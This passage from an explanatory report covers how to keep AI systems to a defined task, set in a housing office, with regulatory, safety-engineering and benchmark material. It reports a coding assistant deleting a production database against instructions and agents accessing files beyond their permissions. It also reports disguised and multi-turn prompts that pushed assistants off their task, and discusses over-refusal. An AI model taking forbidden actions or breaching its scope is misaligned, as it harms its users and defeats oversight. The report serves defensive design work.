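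- **Assets** are what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or equipment.

Assessors check the combinations for hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, then add safeguards and rate it again until the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a skin-cancer classifier could miss cancers in patients with darker skin if its training data underrepresents them. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable.

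The second heading also covers the human reviewer's role. Khlaaf borrows a list of nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and carrying responsibility. An officer who carries responsibility needs to be named on the letter, while one who corrects errors needs time and access to the file. An office that records only "human in the loop" can easily end up with an officer who carries responsibility when it was counting on one who corrects errors.

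Khlaaf also separates what a system should achieve from the harm it must not cause. A self-driving car should get into the correct lane for a turn, but it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve hard. Developers who only check that a system does what they intended will miss such harms. A letter sorter could be right 97% of the time and still misplace every appeal, so the specification has a separate rule for appeals instead of relying on average accuracy.

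The likelihood rating is the weak point, and Khlaaf partly concedes this by leaving the estimation of likelihoods to future work. Suppose the office let the model sort appeals, which make up one letter in a hundred, and the model misplaced 3% of them. That would be about three misplaced appeals in every 10,000 letters. Khlaaf's "occasional" band starts at one in a thousand, so this hazard would rank lower. But the same band also covers anything that "will occur several times", and at a thousand letters a week the office would misplace about 16 appeals a year. Because a small rate is misleading at high volume, the office should record both the rate and the yearly count.

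The five headings also leave out much of what makes a driving domain useful, because only some of them describe conditions an engineer could measure, such as rain or speed. They are a good checklist for a risk assessment because they help assessors think of who could be harmed and how, but the office would still need the lines on inputs, outputs and actions.

### Describing a domain by probabilities

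Even a complete list of conditions isn't enough to test a system, because it doesn't include how often each one occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so neither test gives the 90.7% accuracy that a customer there would get.

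Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach a probability to every condition in the domain. The main example is obstacle detection for automatic trains. In a complicated domain, nobody could estimate the probability of every combination of conditions, such as fog on a curved track at dusk in November. Engineers therefore give the overall frequency of each condition and describe how conditions depend on one another, for instance that summer days are usually warmer. An algorithm then works out a consistent set of probabilities for the combinations. The engineers can use these to draw test cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many they need for a given accuracy.

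The office can apply the basic idea without the algorithm. If *wᵢ* is the share of letters of one kind and *aᵢ* is the model's accuracy on that kind, overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_i w_i a_i.$$

A model that is right on 99% of typed letters and 85% of handwritten ones is 97% accurate overall when one letter in seven is handwritten. If the office's website breaks down and half the letters arrive handwritten, accuracy drops to 92%, although the model hasn't changed. The office can predict this drop from its old test results by weighting the two accuracies by the new shares of typed and handwritten letters.

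Realistic proportions suit estimating an average, but they are inefficient for studying rare, serious cases. A random sample would need about 6,000 letters to include 60 appeals. It is better to test such cases separately, using every example in the archive, and then weight the results by frequency to calculate the average loss.

### When the domain is open language

A self-driving car can measure many of the limits of its domain with instruments that play no part in its driving decisions. A rain sensor and a map can show that the car is leaving its domain even if its driving software makes a mistake. Whether a letter belongs in the model's domain often depends on what the letter means, and the office is unsure the model can understand that. The office avoids part of this problem by defining the boundary with facts outside the text, such as who sent the letter and what the office last decided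 about that sender.

Language also leaves less room for a safety margin. Rain usually gets heavier gradually, so engineers can stop a car well before conditions become dangerous. But a single sentence on the last page can turn a four-page letter about a leaking roof into an appeal, while the letter still resembles the repair letters that the model sorts well.

It is also harder to establish how often each kind of input occurs. Weather records and maps cover decades, but nobody has a comparable record of what people might ask a general chatbot. One advantage of a narrow task is that a useful record may already exist, such as a housing office's ten-year archive of letters. But the archive can go out of date if tenants start writing their letters with AI.

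Park argues that some requests are too vague for developers to specify the task fully in advance, such as when an employee tells an agent to prepare for a business trip to Busan next week. The agent has to work out the rest when it gets the request, using the company's travel rules and the employee's calendar and past preferences, and then confirm the result with the employee. This seems right for details such as the choice of hotel. But letting the agent set its own boundary would be a mistake, because an agent that misunderstands a request would also misjudge its limits. Park's travel agent does have fixed limits, including a block on unauthorised business-class tickets. Park offers no measurements of how well this approach works, and the formula meant to prove that agents converge on their goals assumes that each round of checking brings them closer.

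A specification for a language system should rely less on its list of inputs than a driving domain does, because nobody can list every letter a tenant might write. The system's outputs are easier to list when they consist of, for example, four labels and one permitted action.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties on a system depend largely on what it is for. The heaviest apply to *high-risk* systems, whose makers must manage risks, keep technical records, and design for accuracy and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One of them, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), concerns eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, and the Act's recitals mention housing assistance. A model that decides housing applications is therefore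 high-risk, whereas Annex III does not list sorting general mail.

Having an officer sign each decision doesn't change this. The Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that, in the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't affect a system's class because it doesn't change what the system is for. In the break-even formula, by contrast, a good check cuts the required success rate from 99.2% to about 94%. The two approaches differ because a regulator has to classify a product before anyone knows how carefully a particular office will check its output.

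Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use falls within Annex III. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, lists four alternative conditions for the exemption. The examples here come from the housing office.

| The system's task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Separating an application's payslips from its identity papers |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Making an officer's decision letter easier to read |
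| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing human assessment | Flagging unusual refusals for a second officer to review |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating an applicant's documents |

According to Freshfields, another law firm, the Commission's examples of a narrow procedural task include classifying documents. Cuatrecasas says the Commission wants providers to interpret all four conditions narrowly. A provider can't split a high-risk system into harmless-looking pieces and exempt each one, because the exemption fails if the pieces together materially influence a decision about a person. Freshfields notes that only genuinely separable components may stay outside the high-risk class.

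The exemption never applies to a listed system that *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or finances. A tool that predicts from payslips whether an applicant will keep up with the rent would be high-risk even if the officer treated the prediction only as preparation. This is another reason for the letter sorter's specification to exclude comments on the tenant.

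An exempt task may still tolerate very little error. If a translation tool turns a monthly income into a weekly one, it more than quadruples the household's income on paper, and the officer may refuse the application in good faith. The exemption depends mainly on how much a system is meant to influence a decision, while error tolerance depends on what happens when the system is wrong, so the office has to assess both.

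The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It keeps the exemption, and providers who use it must still document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, though with less information than before. It also postpones the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

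Providers have an incentive to describe a product broadly to customers and narrowly to regulators. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising or examples promote the excluded use. DLA Piper (2026) considers this a presumption against broadly marketed systems and expects many providers of general-purpose AI to find it hard to overcome. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

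If the housing office starts using a general chatbot that isn't high-risk to decide applications, it has also changed the chatbot's intended purpose and may take on the legal duties of a provider. The office has a chance to notice before this happens if the specification names the permitted task and who may approve a new one.

### Intended use in US medical-device law

American medical-device law also depends on purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, or preventing disease. Regulators can infer that intention from labels, advertising, and the product's design, so a disclaimer alone isn't enough to exempt a product. The same language model could therefore underlie an unregulated tool for booking appointments and a regulated tool for detecting strokes.

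In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, a product must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

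The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation did not qualify for the exemption from the FDA's medical device rules, while software that offered a list of options could. The FDA now intends not to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive for makers to pad a list with treatments that no doctor should choose.

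The last condition makes verification part of the legal boundary, which the Commission declined to do for high-risk systems in Europe. This condition is also why the FDA has been wary of software for emergencies, where a doctor has no time to review anything. But it requires only that the doctor be able to check the reasoning. In the law-school-test experiment described earlier, people whose only task was to judge a model's answers missed more than half of its errors. A hospital would have to measure how many of the software's mistakes its own doctors catch.

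### Functional safety

Engineers in factories, railways and chemical plants start from the harm instead of the product's purpose. They look for hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable, and add a *safety function* where the risk is too high. For a metal press, this could be a light curtain that stops the machine when a hand comes near. The more severe and likely the injury, the more dependable the safety function has to be. Under the general standard, IEC 61508, engineers choose among four *safety integrity levels*. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the earlier rule for clean tests to the standard's failure rates.

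| Level | Highest failure rate when the function is needed | Clean tests to show it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Software engineers don't usually reach the higher levels by testing alone. As Khlaaf explains, a worn part fails at random, but software fails because of a mistake in its design, so the standards call for stricter design methods as the level rises. Many of those methods, such as automatic analysis of the code, don't carry over to machine learning, because a model's developers design how it learns but don't directly determine what it learns.

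ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, extends this approach to AI and grades each use by how close it comes to a safety function. The examples below continue with the metal press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | A camera model stops the press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions | A model warns that the light curtain's sensors are wearing out |
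| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, with or without automated decisions | A model writes tests for the light curtain's software |
| C | Works outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly | A model speeds up the press, so hands trigger the curtain more often |
| D | Works outside the safety system and can't affect it | A model plans the staff rota |

The report combines these levels with three classes of technology. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, which are available. Nobody has yet identified adequate methods for the third, which probably includes large language models used for open-ended decisions. ISO and IEC have begun work on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to set firmer requirements.

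The standards are about physical harm, but the housing office can borrow the reasoning. Its safety function is the procedure that tracks appeal deadlines. A model that sorts all the mail is at level C, because if it misroutes an appeal, the tracking never starts. Once ordinary code diverts letters from refused households to a clerk, the model is much closer to level D. The office then needs less reliability from the model because it has changed what the model can affect.

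### BLOOM's out-of-scope list

All these boundaries have an effect only if somebody applies them. An early example of a boundary with little to enforce it comes from BLOOM, a large language model that over a thousand volunteer researchers in the BigScience project finished training in 2022. BigScience published a *model card*, a document describing what a model is for and where it falls short, on BLOOM's page at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The card lists high-stakes settings, critical decisions, and any use with material consequences for a person's livelihood or wellbeing as out of scope. These uses include scoring people for jobs or credit, writing reliable summaries, and making predictions that must be correct.

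This is close to pure task scoping, since several of these uses are on the list because they need correct answers. But a model card is only advice. The binding restrictions are in a separate list in the licence from BigScience (2022), which bars, for example, fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, but doesn't mention unreliable summaries. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the project drew on the model card and the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, when drafting the restrictions.

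The licence requires anyone who distributes the model to bind their own users to the same restrictions. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) hope that the restrictions will spread this way and become a norm among developers. They don't study the means of enforcement, because these vary so much between countries. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but anyone can download BLOOM and run it on a computer that BigScience can't access.

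A city that ran BLOOM on its own server to automatically refuse housing applications would probably breach the licence. Nothing in the model would prevent this, and neither BigScience nor the applicants would be likely to find out.

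## Keeping a language model to its task

A written boundary defines for staff what a system is for, but it doesn't limit what the underlying model can do. Suppose the housing office gives its officers a tool that drafts replies to tenants, and an officer pastes in a family's payslips and asks whether they qualify for housing. This is an *out-of-scope request*, one that falls outside the task boundary. The tool should refuse it or pass it on, because the office has never tested the model on eligibility. However, a general language model will probably answer fluently and give reasons.

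A language model answers questions outside its task because developers train it to follow instructions of every kind, and then to refuse harmful ones. That training does not teach it to answer a harmless question about payslips in one office and refuse it in another. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* that models trained to avoid toxic content still answer irrelevant questions. Their examples include shopping assistants that give coding advice.

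Developers also have reasons to make helping the default. In describing how its model Claude should behave, Anthropic says that unhelpfulness has real downsides and is never automatically safe. But Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict it to their core use. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should comply without being given a reason, much as a new employee would. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* likewise put a developer's instructions above a user's, and OpenAI's own above both. The housing office can therefore narrow the model's job, but it has to make the restriction work.

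A correct answer can still be out of scope. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains the settings of a clinical research program. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, even sound advice could breach regulations or professional rules, and tests that check only whether answers are correct would miss this.

### Wrong acceptance and wrong refusal

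A tool that refuses every request stays within its scope but is useless, so any test of how well a tool keeps to its scope has to count both the out-of-scope requests it answers and the legitimate requests it refuses. Researchers call the second mistake *over-refusal*.

Over-refusal is easy to underestimate because most requests are legitimate. Suppose the officers send the drafting tool 1,000 requests a week, 50 of them out of scope, and a filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It stops about 48 out-of-scope requests, but also about 48 of the 950 legitimate ones. Half of its refusals are then mistakes, and officers may start to treat every refusal as an error to work around.

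Explaining a request can make a model more likely to refuse it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four small open models of the kind an institution can run on its own computers, and found that they refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts began with a claim of authority the models couldn't verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. A housing office that runs a small model in-house to protect tenants' data should therefore test it on ordinary requests, phrased the way officers phrase them, in every language they use.

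### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest way to restrict a model is to tell it what its job is. Developers do this in the *system prompt*, text that they place before every conversation. The housing office might write that the assistant only drafts replies to tenants' letters and must refer anything else to a supervisor.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the priority of the system prompt to privileges on a computer. Code enforces a computer's privileges, but a model only learns from training to put the system prompt first, and it can fail to do so. One of the paper's test assistants writes sales emails and has instructions not to engage with other topics. When a user requested an email asking Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, for help cancelling a subscription, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote it, while GPT-4o explained that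 it only helps with sales.

Models follow long lists of rules less reliably, even when users don't try to get around them. Mu and colleagues added between one and twenty rules to an adventure game's system prompt, each requiring certain text in a certain situation. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules approached twenty. The real system prompts in the study contained 5.1 such rules on average.

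Current models can probably follow more rules than models from early 2025 could, but a short prompt is still safer. The housing office can keep its prompt short by leaving out any rule that ordinary code can apply, such as which senders' letters go straight to a clerk.

### A separate relevance check

The office can also have a second program judge whether each request is relevant before it reaches the drafting model. This *relevance classifier* only judges relevance, so no request can make it write a letter. Its designers need examples of relevant and irrelevant requests, which a new product doesn't have. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) uses a language model to invent them. The paper notes that invented requests may not resemble real ones, and that "off topic" is hard to define when the assistant's job is very open-ended.

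In a conversation, the classifier also needs to know what came before. "I've found it now" is irrelevant on its own, but makes perfect sense if the assistant asked for a serial number ten messages earlier. Pi, Bagavan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shoot The Breeze*, designed a check for Amazon's customer service that compares each new sentence with every earlier stretch of the conversation. For each pair, a small language model estimates the probability that the two belong together. If *m* is the logarithm of the highest probability and *a* is the average of the logarithms, the main part of the score is

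$$F = (1 + \tanh m)\,m - \tanh(m)\,a.$$

When one earlier passage fits the new sentence well, *m* is close to 0 and the score is close to *m*, so a single good match is enough. When nothing fits, *m* is strongly negative, tanh *m* approaches −1, and the score moves towards the average.

Pi and colleagues report that their check beats the usual methods, especially in long conversations. They tested it on 4,000 conversations in which Amazon staff played customers with questions about video streaming. In a quarter of these, the last sentence drifted to a different customer-service matter. The payslip question drifts in a similar way. It is still about housing, so a classifier that only looks for housing vocabulary would let it through.

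### Training the model to refuse

Developers can change the model instead of adding a second program. They can *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. For task scoping, the examples pair legitimate requests with good answers and out-of-scope requests with refusals.

In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA fine-tuned language models to stay on topic. They used language models to write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as health, travel and tax, and five off-topic questions to insert into each conversation. For instance, after booking a flight, the customer asks how to get a pilot's licence. They tested the models on banking conversations, which they had kept out of the training. After fine-tuning, NVIDIA's own model declined 99% of off-topic questions, up from 23%. It also answered 99.8% of on-topic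 messages, up from 97.5%, so the gain did not come from refusing more of everything.

Those off-topic questions were rather simple, however. Sreedhar and colleagues asked two experts to write harder ones for 20 of the banking conversations, and every model did worse on them, although the fine-tuned models kept a large lead. The scoring was also crude. It detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry", so it would count a refusal worded differently as an acceptance.

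*Preference training* uses pairs of answers. Developers mark a proper answer as better than a refusal when the request is in scope, and the refusal as better when it is out of scope. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, so the model learns from every example both what it should and should not do.

### Using the model's internal activity

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. These numbers reflect what the request is about, often more reliably than the wording of the model's answer does. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to decide whether to accept the request, without changing the model. Yunis and colleagues built a probe that averages the numbers over all the words of the request at each layer, joins the averages, and feeds them to a small neural network.

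*Circuit breakers*, which other researchers first designed for dangerous requests, go further and disrupt the activity. Let *h* be the model's internal activity on a request before the training and *h*′ its activity afterwards. The training tries to make two quantities small:

$$L_{\text{accept}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{refuse}} = \max(0, \cos(h, h')).$$

The quantity on the left applies to accepted requests and is zero when their activity hasn't changed. The quantity on the right applies to refused requests and reaches zero once the new activity is at right angles to the old, which means little of the original processing remains. The model then can't produce a useful answer, and it doesn't politely decline. It often repeats the same fragment, so a real product would have to detect the broken output and show the user a proper message.

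An office that rents a model over the internet usually can't use either method, because both need access to the model's internals. It would have to run an open model or rely on the vendor.

### How the methods compare

Yunis and colleagues made an early systematic comparison of all these methods except the stand-alone classifier. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results below are for Mistral 7B as an assistant for six kinds of language task, including summarising and judging whether a review is positive. In the training data, the requests to refuse were all mathematics problems or simulated computer programs. The "new kinds" in the last column were quiz questions and everyday requests, such as asking for a lunch recipe.

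| Method | In-scope requests wrongly refused | Out-of-scope requests refused, familiar kinds | Out-of-scope requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |

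The last column matters most because no office can list everything its staff might ask. On new kinds of request, fine-tuning did worse than the system prompt alone. The model had apparently learned to recognize mathematics problems rather than the limits of its task. The probe did best on new kinds of request, but it rejected almost one in five legitimate requests. Results varied considerably between kinds of request, so small differences in the table mean little.

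More varied examples largely correct fine-tuning's weakness at refusing new kinds of request. Yunis and colleagues increased the number of different tasks among the refused examples but kept the total at 2,048. With little variety, circuit breakers were better at refusing new kinds of request, but with more variety, simple fine-tuning gave the best results overall. The number of examples mattered much less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. If the housing office collects its own examples, ten requests each about eligibility, legal advice, translation and staff holidays should therefore train a model better than forty requests about eligibility alone.

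Fine-tuning also has the advantage of training the model on its permitted tasks. The model's average score on the six tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is best. Circuit breakers left the score at 0.25 and did not reduce the 10% rate of wrongful refusals caused by the system prompt.

When Yunis and colleagues tried to get around the restrictions, no method was close to perfect. The probe and circuit breakers held up better than the system prompt and fine-tuning, which did poorly. This is probably because fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's activity mainly at the end of a request, while circuit breakers changed it throughout. But circuit breakers are hard to set up, since small changes in training length caused large swings in the results. The researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless the available examples are all alike.

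### Twenty-one assistants with one job each

In September 2025, Lei, Gumma and colleagues published a larger test, *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, with examples of both. They ran the assistants on 20 open models and 6 closed ones.

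Every assistant received legitimate questions, which three people had checked, and 3,351 plainly irrelevant ones from the general-knowledge test MMLU. It also received the irrelevant questions disguised to look relevant to its job.

On average, three of the stronger open models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B) failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the disguised questions, but according to its results that is the increase in percentage points. Across the twelve models in the main comparison, including smaller ones, the averages were about 30% and 74%.

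Lei and colleagues combine both kinds of mistake in one score. If *A* is the percentage of legitimate questions that the assistant accepts and *R* is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised questions, the score is

$$S = \frac{2AR}{A + R}.$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of the legitimate questions and refused 69.73% of the plain irrelevant ones, but only 4.21% of the disguised ones. *R* is therefore 36.97, and

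$$S = \frac{2 \times 99.62 \times 36.97}{99.62 + 36.97} \approx 53.9.$$

An ordinary average of *A* and *R* would have given 68. A model that accepted everything would score 0.

Closed models ranged from excellent to very poor:

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain irrelevant questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
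| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

So the best models of 2025 could keep to a narrow job with only a system prompt, at least on these questions. Developers have since replaced all of them, and the newest flagships may well do better. But GPT-5's result suggests that general ability doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to its job, and the cheaper models, which a business is more likely to use for a simple job, were much less dependable. High scores don't mean a model is secure, either. Using a further alteration that they don't disclose, Lei and colleagues got assistants built on ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer questions outside their jobs.

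Among open models, neither size nor reasoning reliably predicted a model's score. Qwen-3 with 8 billion parameters scored 79.3, slightly higher than the version with 235 billion. When allowed to reason before answering, one version of Qwen-3 improved from 65 to 89, while another of nearly the same size fell from 72 to 34.

A model that answers one irrelevant question also tends to answer more. Lei and colleagues tested this on a single assistant for personnel questions. They began with a disguised irrelevant question that the model was likely to accept, then continued the conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain irrelevant questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. Gemma-3 27B still refused nearly all the plain questions, but refused far fewer of the disguised ones than before. A drafting tool can limit this damage by starting a new conversation for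 each letter.

### What a single score hides

The score gives disguised questions the same weight as plain ones, and wrongful refusals the same weight as wrongful answers. Neither weighting suits every office. Mistral 24B scores 80.0 and Qwen-3 235B scores 77.8, but Mistral refuses 27% of legitimate questions while Qwen refuses 1%. Mistral scores higher because it does better on disguised questions, which the housing office's own staff have little reason to ask.

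Suppose again that the office receives 1,000 requests a week, with 50 out of scope and none of those disguised. Suppose also that each wrongful refusal takes ten minutes of an officer's time, and that each eligibility question the model answers wastes 53 minutes on average, as the earlier figures for unchecked decisions imply. At the benchmark's rates, the office would lose a little under two hours a week with Qwen. With Mistral it would lose about 43 hours, nearly all of it on letters the tool should have drafted. Disguised questions would deserve more weight for a chatbot open to the public, where some people enjoy pushing a system off its task.

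The way researchers ask for a refusal can matter as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 25% of the plain irrelevant questions in OffTopicEval. In *PVDetector* (2026), the same model in a single-purpose role refused 99% of a sample from the same general-knowledge test and 84% of a sample of everyday requests. It accepted more than 99% of legitimate questions in both studies. PVDetector's prompt told the model to begin each reply by stating whether it would answer, but the roles and system prompts also differed, so this instruction may not fully explain the gap. Still, adding it to a prompt takes almost no effort.

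### Reminders after the request

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short reminder after each question, either to return to the system prompt before responding or to reduce the question to its simplest form and respond to that. Neither reminder requires any training.

The reminders helped some models much more than others. With the system-prompt reminder, Llama-3.3 70B refused 85% of the disguised questions instead of 4%, and its score rose from 53.9 to 95.0. Qwen-3 30B's score rose from 65.1 to 91.9. GPT-5, which had less room to improve, gained about three points with either reminder.

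Other models became too cautious. With the same reminder, the share of legitimate questions that Gemma-3 27B accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 97% to 57%. In Hindi, Mistral 24B's share fell from two thirds to less than one fifth, although the reminder had improved its score in English. If the housing office had tested the reminder only in English, and only on questions the tool should refuse, it would have seen only improvement.

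Engineers can also push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works, a technique called *activation steering*. Lei and colleagues found the direction by comparing the model's activity under the normal system prompt and under a reversed one, which told it to accept what it should refuse. In trials with three small models and two assistants, steering added 3 to 17 points, but they had to search for the best layer and strength, which differed from case to case. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies steering to models that handle images as well as text, and reports a better balance between refusal and over-refusal than competing methods.

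### Learning from in-scope requests alone

Most of these training methods need examples of what to refuse, preferably varied ones, but the housing office's archive of letters contains only examples of what to accept. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, May 2026) proposes a method that learns only from in-scope text and leaves the model unchanged.

It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks the activity in one layer of a model into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "company acquisitions". The method has three steps:

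1. For each in-scope example, it records the ten strongest features in every layer, after removing features that are active in almost any text.
2. It counts how often each feature in one layer occurs together with each feature in the next, and turns the counts into probabilities. If feature *i* appears with feature *j* in *C* cases out of *N*, the probability is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C + \alpha}{N + \alpha D},$$

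where *D* is the number of possible features. The small constant *α* keeps a combination that never occurred from having a probability of zero.

3. For a new request, it averages −log *p* over all the combinations of active features. A high average means that the request passes through the model in a way that in-scope text seldom does.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with a strong existing method, which also needs only in-scope text but has to fine-tune a copy of the model on it. It then compares the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to a new text. The table shows the share of legitimate texts each method would wrongly refuse if the threshold were set to catch 95% of out-of-scope ones. The models are the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

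| In-scope and out-of-scope texts | New method, 2B | Existing method, 2B | New method, 9B | Existing method, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, against film reviews | 62% | 1% | 34% | 2% |
| One news topic, against three others (average) | 36% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| 150 specific kinds of user request, against others | 83% | 56% | 48% | 64% |

The new method is well behind when the out-of-scope texts are very different from the in-scope ones, but ahead when they are similar news stories on another topic. The bottom row shows the test closest to an office assistant's work, and none of its results are good enough for practical use. Even the best would mean rejecting almost half of all legitimate requests. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate 150 narrow purposes, which would explain why the larger model did better.

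A filter that learns from in-scope text alone still has to be tested on out-of-scope examples. The office could set the threshold so that 98% of its old letters pass, and it would know its rate of wrongful refusals. But it would have to collect some out-of-scope requests and try them to find out how many get through.

Some of the method's errors are disagreements about where the boundary lies. When business news was in scope and technology news was not, the technology stories it accepted were mostly about company earnings, such as a report on Intel's profits. The housing office would have the same problem if an officer asked the tool to draft a refusal letter and give the reasons. If the officer has already decided the case, this is ordinary drafting, but if not, the model is deciding eligibility. No classifier can tell the two apart from the wording. The office could instead have the tool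 draft such a letter only after an officer has recorded a decision and the reasons for it.

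## Limiting what a system can do

If the drafting tool stays locked until an officer records a decision, the housing office no longer has to rely on a model to recognise an eligibility question. Ordinary software checks the file and passes the request on only if it finds a decision, so the lock works regardless of how the model would have answered. System prompts, fine-tuning and relevance checks only make a model less likely to answer outside its task.

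Withholding permission for an action can prevent it even when a system doesn't follow instructions. In 2025, the Replit coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. If its account had lacked permission to delete that database, the attempt would only have produced an error message.

Permission limits prevent only some errors, though. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) observes that guardrails offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement of limited scope. Withholding permission to send mail guarantees that the model sends nothing, but doesn't make its drafts more tactful. The office can ask for tact in the prompt, though this doesn't guarantee it. The office needs both methods, and should reserve permission limits for the errors that would harm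 it most.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for a general design principle that safety should rest on parts engineers understand, kept as small and simple as possible, because developers can't fully inspect what an AI component has learned. Other researchers try to make the AI itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome these efforts but don't think anyone can yet rely on them for critical work.

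### Tools and data

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through *tools*, which are programs that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them, such as one that looks up a record or sends an email. The office decides which tools exist. Its letter sorter needs only one, to place a letter in a queue. Its drafting system has to read a tenant's record and save a draft, but it doesn't need to send anything.

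Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents stay within their permissions. They built 210 tasks in eight fields, including healthcare, finance and legal work, many of them for teams of agents with different roles. For the average task, their rules cover about 55 pairings of a role with a tool, of which 8.5 are useful, 18.7 are unnecessary and 27.9 are forbidden. Hidden logs recorded every step, because an agent can return a good answer after opening files it wasn't allowed to see.

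Across ten set-ups, task completion was a poor indicator of whether the agents had followed the rules, and violations accumulated as runs grew longer. An office that judged its drafting tool only by the finished letters would miss these violations.

Most of the breaches concerned the records that agents opened and the information they passed to one another. Limiting an agent to a few tools is therefore not enough, because it can still use a permitted tool on the wrong record. If the look-up tool requires a tenant's number, for example, the model can enter the wrong one and put a neighbour's debts in the letter. The office can instead have ordinary software supply the number from the case the officer has open. The model can then open only that tenant's record, though it may still misread it.

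### Fixed output formats

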